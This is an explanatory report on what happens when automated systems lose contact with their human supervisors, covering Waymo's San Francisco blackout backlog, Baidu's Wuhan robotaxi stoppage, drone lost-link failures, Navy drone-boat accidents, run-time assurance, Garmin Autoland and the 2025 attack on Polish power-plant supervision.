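City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The transportation authority reported that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the blackout. The hotline had failed in the same way as remote assistance, in that people beside a stuck car could not reach anyone able to move it.

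The city and Waymo disagree about how much work the stopped cars made for first responders. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance". According to The Voice of San Francisco, she said they had moved many of the cars. Waymo knew of two that they had moved, and the transportation authority confirmed at least two. The city's complaint does not depend on the higher number, because a few cars in the wrong place can do a lot of harm.

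Some experts at first thought the cars might have lost contact with their remote staff, because the blackout had also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its later accounts, Waymo mentions only the backlog. A high share of the cars eventually drove on, which fits a slow queue better than a network failure, though some cars may also have lost their connection.

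Koopman told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as cars began to have trouble. The timeline largely supports him, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Stopping earlier would have made it harder for people to get home, because the city's trains were also running a reduced service. Recalled cars also have to cross dark intersections on their way to the depot, and may send more requests as they go. Both problems would have been smaller at 17:00 than at 18:00.

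### An invented queue

A made-up example shows how suddenly such a backlog can appear. Suppose 800 cars are driving in the blackout area and 30 agents are on duty. Each request for help takes one agent 30 seconds, so the agents can answer 60 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request every 40 minutes of driving, so the 800 cars together send 20 a minute.

In the blackout, each car sends a request once every 8 minutes. That makes 100 requests a minute, but the agents can answer only 60, so the backlog at first grows by 40 a minute. The growth then slows because a waiting car sends no new requests. About 150 cars are waiting after five minutes and about 230 after ten. The number settles at 320, when the 480 cars still moving generate the 60 requests a minute that the agents can handle. At that point, the average wait is a little over five minutes.

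The same arithmetic gives the result for other levels of demand (all figures invented):

| Each moving car asks every | Requests per minute if all cars are moving | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Average wait, including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 20 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 16 minutes | 50 | 24 | 30 seconds |
| 12 minutes | 67 | 80 | 1.3 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 100 | 320 | 5.3 minutes |
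| 4 minutes | 200 | 560 | 9.3 minutes |

Requests can rise to two and a half times their normal rate with almost no effect on waiting. If they then double, 320 cars are stuck. Real requests arrive in bunches, so waits would begin to lengthen somewhat earlier. This sudden change may explain why Waymo's fleet kept working from noon until 17:00 and then jammed within the hour. A manager could see trouble coming by watching the number of requests, because waiting times alone would give little warning.

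In the blackout example, the queue would clear if the number of agents doubled to 60 or if a software change halved the number of questions. Withdrawing 320 cars before they got stuck would reduce demand to what 30 agents could just handle. Only the software change needs neither spare staff nor a clear road to the depot.

A real queue can be worse than this one. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Photographs from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so an agent could respond to a car that was stuck behind another still waiting for help. A car blocking a fire engine is also more urgent than twenty cars beside the kerb, but agents who answer requests in order of arrival will give it no priority.

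### Wuhan on 31 March

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 20:57 that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police preliminarily found that more than 100 cars had stopped because of a "system malfunction", AP (2026) reported. Officials reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

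In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a passenger named Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026) that his car had stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. About half an hour later, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency button in the cabin got a response. Lu could have opened the door, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. The journey took nearly two hours instead of about 20 minutes.

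The police statement establishes that many cars stopped on the same evening and that the fault was in Baidu's system, but it does not identify the part that failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost communication with the company's servers than suffered a driving software failure, because so many had stopped together. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a communication fault or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation.

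The passengers' evidence does not establish why the cars stopped. Lu's message gave the network as the cause, but another passenger's screen read "Driving system malfunction". Lu's car eventually moved out of the way, which suggests that it could still drive, but it is unclear whether its software or a remote person moved it. Zhu's inference from the number of cars is reasonable but limited. A hundred cars are unlikely to break down independently in one evening, so they probably shared a cause, but that could have been either a lost connection or a faulty software update sent to all of them.

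If the Wuhan cars did stop because they lost contact, each followed a rule that looks fail-safe for a single vehicle. When a whole fleet follows that rule, one failed server can block roads across a city. San Francisco's cars also shared a weak point, their pool of agents, but they sent requests to it one at a time, and Waymo had about an hour to notice the problem.

### Stop, pull over or drive on

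Stopping in the lane makes most sense when a car's sensors or software are no longer reliable. It requires the least working equipment and avoids moving a vehicle that may not detect what is around it. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, but then moved again and dragged the person about six metres, which staying stopped would have avoided.

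Even a simple stop requires a working system on board. In 2021 a rounding error shut down the automation in a Pony.ai test car, which hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Stopping is also much more dangerous on a fast road than on a city street. A following driver at 80 km/h needs roughly 70 metres to react and brake, and may not expect a stationary car in the middle lane.

Pulling over suits a car that has lost its connection but can still detect its surroundings and steer, because it clears the lane and gives passengers a safer place to get out. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often pull over when they cannot reach an agent in time, and Zhu thought that Baidu's cars should have done so. But cars cannot always pull over right away. An elevated road may have no shoulder, a hundred cars cannot all use the same stretch of kerb, and a car at the front of a queue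 at an unlit traffic light may have to cross the intersection before it can leave the road.

Some of the methods that Zheng and colleagues review keep several options open before a problem is confirmed. A car could similarly plan for a slow answer from its remote staff. For instance, it might send its question before reaching the intersection and wait at the last place where it would not block anyone.

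San Francisco provides the best argument for letting the cars drive on without help. They already had a rule for dark signals, and the agent's answer was an extra check. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car continuing by itself, so in many cases the wait may have added delay without adding much safety. A car that needs no answer also cannot get stuck in a queue. But the software requests help because it is uncertain, and a wrong guess at a busy intersection could kill someone, while a needless wait usually delays the car by a few minutes. The 96% figure also does not measure how many cars would have made a mistake if they had gone ahead earlier, because they moved after an agent had answered or the situation had changed.

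The best response therefore depends on what has failed. A car whose sensors may be faulty should stop, a working car that has lost its connection should pull over if it can, and a car in a situation it has handled thousands of times should probably keep driving. Continuing to drive is the hardest to justify in advance because it requires evidence of how often the software is right when it is unsure, which Waymo has but has not published.

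### Waymo's changes

Waymo's main change was to reduce how often its cars send requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and leads to fewer requests about dark signals. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. In the hypothetical queue, this alert would sound while there was still spare capacity. FirstEnergy, by contrast, needed an alert for an unusual lack of alarms.

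The company also told the March hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. It apologised for the disruption, but argued in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator to address in the current proceeding.

These measures should help in the next blackout, but they are less reassuring for an earthquake, which might close roads, scatter debris and damage phone networks, raising many kinds of question at once. Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and thought regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former federal safety adviser, wanted backup remote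 staff for catastrophic failures. Both favoured extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

### China's pause on permits

A few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese authorities suspended new permits for level 4 vehicles nationwide, which prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering more cities, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies also required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews.

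The pause also covered Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide, though existing services could continue. The pause was hard on companies whose cars had not stopped, but other fleets could have had the same weakness if the fault lay in how robotaxis depend on their servers. In Wuhan, Apollo Go had suspended operations across the city and then gradually resumed them.

### California's rules on remote staff

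California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, having started work on them well before the blackout. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence. The state accepts foreign licences, which matters to Waymo because half of its agents are in the Philippines. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the standards for remote staff to commercial fleets as well as test fleets.

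The power to stop a car helps when it is moving and should not be. San Francisco had the opposite problem. The rules that bear more directly on it concern emergencies:

- Since 1 July 2026 companies have had to staff a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds.
- Officials at the scene must be able to reach remote staff through a voice link in the car, also within 30 seconds.
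- Officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave it within two minutes.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the last two, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms that the emergency provisions took effect on schedule. They would have dealt with the 53-minute hold. But the 30-second limit covers calls from officials, not requests from cars waiting for an agent's advice, so a company could answer every call on time and still have a long queue of cars. Similarly, the two-minute rule sets a deadline for sending the instruction, but a car stuck behind another robotaxi cannot follow it.

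Companies must also describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and what the cars do if the software is too badly damaged to reach one. They have to report each "immobilization", including how long the car stood, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. Waymo would not give the city these details.

However, an immobilization counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. Under this definition, at most about 63 of San Francisco's 1,593 stops would need a report, and a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove itself away would not need one. The state's utilities commission, the CPUC, which separately regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, uses the wider definition that produced the figure of 1,593. Waymo still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its regular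 reports to the CPUC, so the public may not see the equivalent number after the next failure.

The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area or hours when problems arise. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Before receiving a permit, companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV to decide how much weight to give a failure of the whole fleet.

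The same rules allow driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds on California's roads for the first time. The Teamsters union has promised to challenge the rules in court, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them. The United States has no federal safety law for driverless vehicles and, according to Senator Markey's office, no federal standard for the people who assist them.

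## Aircraft and vessels that lose contact with their operator

Designers of uncrewed aircraft and vessels decide in advance what the machine will do if the data connection to its operator breaks, a failure the industry calls a lost link. They do this because these machines, unlike a robotaxi, cannot simply stop. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, a helicopter can hover only while its fuel lasts, and a boat with its engine off drifts.

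The programmed response to a lost link can also fail. In August 2010 an uncrewed US Navy helicopter lost its link over Maryland and flew towards Washington, although its software should have brought it home. Accidents can also happen while the link is working. In June 2025 a Navy drone boat capsized the vessel towing it after receiving a command that nobody meant to send.

### From missed heartbeats to a preset action

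Uncrewed aircraft routinely lose the link to their operator. A hill may block the signal, another transmitter may interfere with it, or a ground station may fail. Most links soon return.

In a typical procedure, the aircraft treats the link as lost after missing several heartbeat signals in a row from the ground. It then flies straight on or circles for a set time in case contact returns. If contact does not return, the aircraft begins an action that the operator chose before take-off. It may also change the code that its transponder sends to air traffic control, so that controllers know nobody is steering.

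If a drone flies at 20 metres a second, takes five seconds to declare the link lost and waits another 30 before responding, it will travel 700 metres in that time. Cutting the wait to five seconds reduces the distance to 200 metres, but many brief dropouts will then end flights unnecessarily.

No preset action is safe everywhere:

| Action | Suits | Can go wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | A short dropout in empty airspace | Someone is jamming the area, so the link stays down until the fuel runs out |
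| Climb | A hill between the aircraft and the antenna | Crewed aircraft or icy cloud are overhead |
| Return to the launch point | A fixed base and a clear route | The base is a ship that has moved, a mast stands on the direct line, or satellite navigation has failed too |
| Land immediately | Flat, empty ground | Water, traffic or a crowd is below |
| End the flight by cutting the engines or opening a parachute | An aircraft heading somewhere it could do more harm | People are underneath |

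The best choice can also change during a flight. A drone that takes off from a field, crosses a town and inspects a bridge over a river can safely land at once only while it is over the field. Operators can set a different action for each leg, but a setting left over from an earlier flight then becomes a hazard that nobody notices until the link drops.

Air traffic controllers cannot query an aircraft that has lost its link, so they need to know beforehand what it will do. For them, a mediocre plan that the aircraft reliably follows may be better than a clever one they cannot predict.

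The procedure must also specify what the aircraft does if the operator's signal returns halfway through. It could obey new commands at once or finish its manoeuvre first. The Fire Scout's software seems to have failed at a similar handover between operator control and the automatic procedure.

### The Fire Scout flies towards Washington

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter made by Northrop Grumman. It weighs 3,150 pounds and is nearly 24 feet long, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. On 2 August 2010, one was supposed to be flying a preprogrammed test route over Webster Field, part of the naval air station at Patuxent River in Maryland, according to a Navy spokesman in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

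The operators of an unmanned Navy helicopter lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it veered north-west and flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet, crossing the outer ring of the restricted airspace around the capital, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. It came within about 40 miles of Washington before the operators switched to another ground control station, restored the link and landed it at Webster Field.

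Accounts differ on how long the helicopter was out of control. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) gives 20 minutes, and ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30. Flying 23 miles in those times would require an average speed of 69 or 46 miles an hour. A helicopter could fly at either speed, so the distance does not show which account is right.

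The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and that the helicopter then dropped the routine and kept flying.

A fault like this could occur if a last command arrived while the software was switching between its mode for obeying the operator and its lost-link mode. The command would cancel the lost-link mode, and if the link then stayed down, the aircraft would wait for an operator who could not reach it. Like the timing fault in the Ohio alarm program, this fault could stay hidden for a long time, and the Navy's Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006.

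The helicopter did transmit the code for lost communications, so its software had apparently recognised the loss but failed to act on it. The code also alerted air traffic controllers. The Navy stayed in touch with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) throughout, and Flying found no reports of conflicts with crewed aircraft. The people responsible had lost control of the helicopter but could still track it, which gave them time to try another ground station.

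The Navy restricted how its Fire Scouts could operate, modified the software and expected to resume flights in early September. The Register describes a US Reaper drone over Afghanistan that also failed to follow its lost-link plan. Its operators could not regain control, and a crewed American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

### Two accidents with Navy drone boats

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a Navy test. One drone boat's engine came on, and the boat accelerated past its towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident. A Navy spokesperson told the site that the drone boat had "received an inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical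 fault had sent it.

Katrina Manson writes in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), that a safety lock was meant to keep the drone boat out of autonomous mode until it was well out to sea. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock.

Once in autonomous mode, the drone boat followed a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object. It could not get that far from the towboat unless the towline between them was longer than 80 metres. The drone boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat. After the towboat capsized, the drone boat turned and headed back towards it at speed, for reasons that remain unclear.

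The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone boat. The captain of another towboat steered between it and the man in the water, and a third crew pulled him out about three minutes after the drone boat first lurched forward. He was not seriously injured. The nearby crews were the only working fallback, and nothing in Manson's account suggests that anyone had assigned them that role.

A person with direct knowledge of the accident told Reuters that it involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and the separate autonomy software (*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China*, Reuters investigation carried in Dawn, 2025). L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, said the operator who made the mistake was not its employee. But a lock that one mistaken message can open gives little protection against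 operator error, and the software also let a boat under tow start steering itself.

The boats now have a physical button that blocks accidental commands of this kind, and they prominently display their current mode. The crew of the McCain lacked such a clear display. As Manson describes them, neither change lets a towboat captain stop the engine of the boat behind.

The other accident followed in July, when a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the first boat's starboard side, jumped over the deck and landed in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of one boat adrift as the other approached at high speed.

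The stalled boat had stopped, as many fallback plans prescribe, but it was in danger because the other boat, for unclear reasons, did not avoid it. Reuters' source attributed this accident to the same mixture of causes, but the Navy and both builders declined to comment. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon unit that had bought the technology for the tests afterwards indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

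### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers cannot test complex software in every situation it will meet. One response is to let it do the work while something simpler keeps it within limits, a method called run-time assurance. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify;
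- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers can test thoroughly or prove correct;
- a decision module that watches the machine's state and gives control to the simple controller before the machine leaves its safe limits.

The standards body ASTM International adapted the idea for aviation in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The standard calls the decision module's two jobs the safety monitor and the switch, and it calls the simple controller the recovery function. Developers can concentrate their strictest checking on these smaller parts. This matters most for software that conventional aviation certification methods do not suit well, such as a trained neural network.

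The hard part is deciding when to switch. Zheng and colleagues express the general scheme as

$$u = \pi^{\ell}(x,\ \pi^{\text{nom}},\ \bar{\sigma})$$

Here π^nom is the command that the complex controller proposes, *x* is the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, and σ̄ is the current situation, such as "sensor failed". The supervisor π^ℓ combines them into *u*, the command that reaches the motors. The supervisor must keep the vehicle within a set of states from which some available command always leads to another state in the same set. This set is usually smaller than the set of states that are safe at the moment.

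A monitor must switch a drone from its complex controller to its simple one well before the drone reaches a boundary. Suppose the drone is flying towards the boundary at 20 metres a second and the simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/2*a* = 400/8 = 50 metres to stop. At 40 metres from the boundary, the drone is still within bounds but can no longer stop in time. If the monitor checks twice a second, the drone may travel another 10 metres between checks, so the switch must happen at least 60 metres out. At twice the speed, that distance rises to 220 metres. A cautious designer will add more for wind and position errors, and each addition reduces the space in which the complex controller can work normally.

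The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. When a drone that can hover nears a boundary, it just has to brake. An aeroplane's recovery function might level the wings and climb, but this only gives more time, because someone or something still has to choose where to land.

### What happens if the checker fails

If the monitor crashes, a fail-open switch leaves the complex controller running without a check. A fail-closed switch hands control to the simple controller when the monitor's regular heartbeat signal stops. Fail-closed is usually better in the air, provided the simple controller can fly the aircraft safely from its position at that moment.

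A heartbeat does not help if the monitor keeps running but has stopped catching violations. Without a test, nobody will notice the failure until the complex controller exceeds its limits, so the risk depends heavily on how often the monitor is tested. Suppose the controller exceeds its limits once every 1,000 flight hours and the monitor fails silently once every 10,000. If a crew tests the monitor before every two-hour flight, a failed monitor will be out of action for an hour on average, or one ten-thousandth of all flying time, and an uncaught violation will occur about once in 10 million hours. If the crew tests the same equipment only every 500 hours, an uncaught violation will occur about once in 40,000 hours, which is 250 times as often.

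That calculation assumes that the monitor and the complex controller fail independently, so the monitor needs at least some data of its own. If both rely on one position sensor and the sensor is wrong, the monitor will approve a bad command. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed in this way, and so did the comparison of airspeeds on flight 447.

A monitor can also take over when nothing is wrong. Each false takeover interrupts a working controller, and people who see many of them will be tempted to turn the monitor off. Stricter limits catch more real faults but cause more false takeovers.

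Finally, the monitor may work but the switch to the simple controller may fail. This most closely matches the Fire Scout, which signalled that it had lost its link but did not carry out the plan. Engineers who test the monitor and the simple controller separately could miss such a fault, so they also need to test the switch, with commands arriving at awkward moments.

No extra layer removes the problem entirely, since a second monitor watching the first could also fail. Run-time assurance helps by making the part designers most depend on small enough to examine properly.

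### Autoland takes over from the pilot

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, takes over from the pilot, whereas on flight 447 the pilots had to take over from the automation. A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a red button, and it starts automatically if it detects a loss of cabin pressure or if the pilot appears unable to respond. It then selects an airport, flies there, reports its actions to air traffic control and lands. A pilot can switch it off at any time.

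The FAA first certified Garmin Autoland in 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft now have it, but Daleo knew of only one recorded use in a real emergency (*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026).

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. At high altitude, people without extra oxygen can lose consciousness within minutes, so the aircraft's automated system allows little time for a response. It first brings the aircraft down to 15,000 feet, and Autoland follows unless the pilots step in, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*.

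Both pilots were conscious but did not intervene. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that they had deliberately left the system on because they were in icy cloud over mountains and did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. They watched the system and were ready to take over, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The operator also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems, which meant that pilots could not get help with only part of the job.

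The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, its original destination according to AvBrief. On the way, an automated voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) confirmed that neither pilot was incapacitated.

Autoland could not reliably distinguish unconscious pilots from pilots who had chosen not to intervene. Taking over was sensible in either case, but reporting a guess about their condition as fact is harder to defend. The mistake did little harm here because controllers would have closed the airport to other traffic for the landing anyway. But it puzzled the local fire department, which found that neither man needed treatment. A controller who believes that both pilots are unconscious may also not try to talk to them. A message such as "no response from pilot" would have been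 accurate.

The landing is encouraging evidence that Autoland can complete a real emergency flight. It is weaker evidence that Autoland can do so with incapacitated pilots, since the two pilots aboard were conscious and ready to correct any mistake. The explanation of their decision comes from the company that operated the aircraft. The FAA opened an investigation, and the National Transportation Safety Board said it was gathering information to decide whether to open one.

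### Rules for drones and ships

Aviation rules tend to require a safe outcome after a lost link and let manufacturers and operators choose how to achieve it. The European Union's Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or to end the flight with less danger to other people. In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds, requires the remote pilot to ensure that the drone will not pose an undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. A pilot can comply by loading a reasonable plan, but the software may still fail to carry it out, as happened with the Fire Scout.

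Autonomous ships had no international code of their own until May 2026, when the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines a fallback state as a predefined state that a ship enters when it cannot stay within its operational envelope, the description of what it can and cannot do. A fallback response must cover entering that state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it, a step that many lost-link plans neglect.

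The code also defines an unsafe state, which includes a ship that has left its envelope because of a fault but has not reached a fallback state. The code applies only to ships, but this definition also describes the Fire Scout's flight well. A rule that only required a fallback plan would not distinguish machines that follow their plan from those that don't.

Under the code, a remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship before it can run that ship. The accompanying record must describe the communication links and the quality of service that the national authority has accepted. Inspectors also test the ship's connection to the centre. The master, or captain, remains responsible for the ship even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). This makes clear who is legally in charge, but a master on shore cannot exercise that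 responsibility without a working link.

The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is non-mandatory. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. The current code covers cargo ships and excludes warships and other government ships in non-commercial service, so it would not have applied to the Navy's drone boats.

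### Weapons that lose their link

An armed machine that loses its link might attack something with nobody able to stop it. The main US policy on this is Directive 3000.09. In what appears to be its original 2012 wording, the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to prepare for degraded or lost communications. In either case, the weapon was not to select and engage targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

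The rule limits what a weapon may begin after losing contact but does not require it to break off an attack that a person has already ordered. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a munition that circles before it strikes, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data connection. That seems consistent with the rule, since an operator had chosen the target. But the operator could no longer call off the strike if, say, a civilian walked into view.

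The clause is also narrower than it may look, because it covers only semi-autonomous weapons. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and attack targets without manual human control. One expected use is in places where communications are jammed or unavailable. Military planners may therefore want a weapon that works without a link, whereas a delivery drone has to recover from losing one.

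The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing the 2012 edition. It covers armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board, and sets guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone applying the directive should check whether there is a newer edition and what it requires after a lost link.

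## The 2025 attack that cut off supervision of Polish power plants

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers cut off at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms from the companies that run the local grid. The farms kept generating electricity, but the companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. The same morning, the attackers stopped the controllers of a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people, and its turbine shut down.

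CERT Polska, one of Poland's national teams for handling computer attacks, described the attack on the farms in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026. It covered the heat plant, which took more than three months to investigate, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published that August. The attackers also tried to erase computers at a larger plant that heats nearly half a million customers. Security software there used decoy files that raised an alert as soon as anything altered them, and it halted the erasure on more than 100 machines.

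Security companies first linked the attack to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group. Britain and the European Union later formally blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

### Supervising a farm with nobody on site

Cables from a wind or solar farm run to a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts and the power enters the local grid. The substation usually has no staff, and a distribution company supervises it from a control room. PSE, the national transmission operator, balances supply and demand across Poland.

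The distribution company's link to the farm depends on a small computer in the substation called a remote terminal unit (RTU). The RTU collects readings, such as the voltage and the positions of switches, and sends them to the company's SCADA system, the kind of software that FirstEnergy's operators used in Ohio. It also receives commands, such as an instruction to open a switch. Substations often have a backup data link, but that does not help if the RTU has failed.

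PSE orders a farm on the local grid to generate less by instructing the distribution company, which instructs the producer, according to the Polish utility Tauron's *redysponowanie zasady i skutki wyłączeń*.

The attackers damaged the software in the RTUs, leaving some restarting endlessly and others with no working system. A few were so badly damaged that engineers could not restore them on site, a manager at the security company Dragos told SecurityWeek in *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*. At some substations the attackers also erased the computer that displays the state of the equipment locally, so a technician who drove there might not have been able to use that screen either.

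The distribution companies suffered both a loss of view and a loss of control, in the sense used for the earlier cases. CyberScoop quoted an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that described the incident the same way.

### Why the farms kept generating

A wind turbine's own controller adjusts the angle of the blades to suit the wind, and an inverter converts the output of solar panels into current that matches the grid's. These fast control loops run on site and do not need instructions from a control room. In Sheridan's model of two nested loops, the attackers broke the outer, supervisory loop and left the inner one running.

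According to SecurityWeek, most industrial devices stay in their last known state when communications fail. For a wind farm, that state is its last setting, because its output still varies with the wind. A farm running without restrictions would continue to do so, and one that an operator had limited to half its capacity would probably stay limited.

| Task | What performs it | After the RTU fails |
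|---|---|---|
| Adjusting to wind or sunlight | Turbine controllers and inverters | Continues |
| Disconnecting after a short circuit | Protection relays in the substation | Continues if the relays work |
| Reducing output when grid frequency is too high | The farm's own controls | Continues if the farm has this function |
| Reducing output on the grid operator's orders | The operator, through the RTU | Stops, unless someone does it by hand |
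| Reporting the farm's condition | The RTU | Stops |

The automatic response to frequency is a useful safeguard because every farm can measure the frequency at its own connection, without a data link. The current in European grids alternates at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less.

The EU's grid code for generators, published on EUR-Lex, requires plants to start reducing their output when the frequency passes a threshold between 50.2 and 50.5 Hz. The size of the reduction depends on a setting called the droop, *s*:

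$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{f-f_1}{50}$$

Here *f* is the frequency, *f*₁ is the threshold and Δ*P*/*P* is the share of its output that the plant cuts. With a threshold of 50.2 Hz and a droop of 5%, a plant would cut its output by 12% if the frequency reached 50.5 Hz. Plants that existed before the code are mostly exempt, so the code may not apply to all the farms that lost contact.

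The code also gives electrical protection priority over operational controls. A protection relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, whether or not anyone in the control room is watching. This local protection makes it reasonable to run a farm unsupervised for a while.

At two sites, the attackers also disabled protection relays, which could not restart. A farm in this condition may still generate normally, but if a short circuit occurred, equipment farther away would have to disconnect the farm, probably more slowly and along with more of the grid. Relays can usually report their own failure, but the report typically travels through the RTU, so operators who have lost contact with the RTU might not learn that the relays have failed. An operator who suspects that both have failed has good reason to disconnect the farm until someone has inspected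 it.

### When unsupervised farms would threaten the grid

CERT Polska concluded that the attack did not affect the stability of the Polish grid. The attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid at that time.

Dragos, which helped investigate one of the affected organisations, was more worried. It thought that suddenly losing this much generation could disturb the grid's frequency enough to cause cascading failures, though it expected local outages rather than a national blackout, according to Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*.

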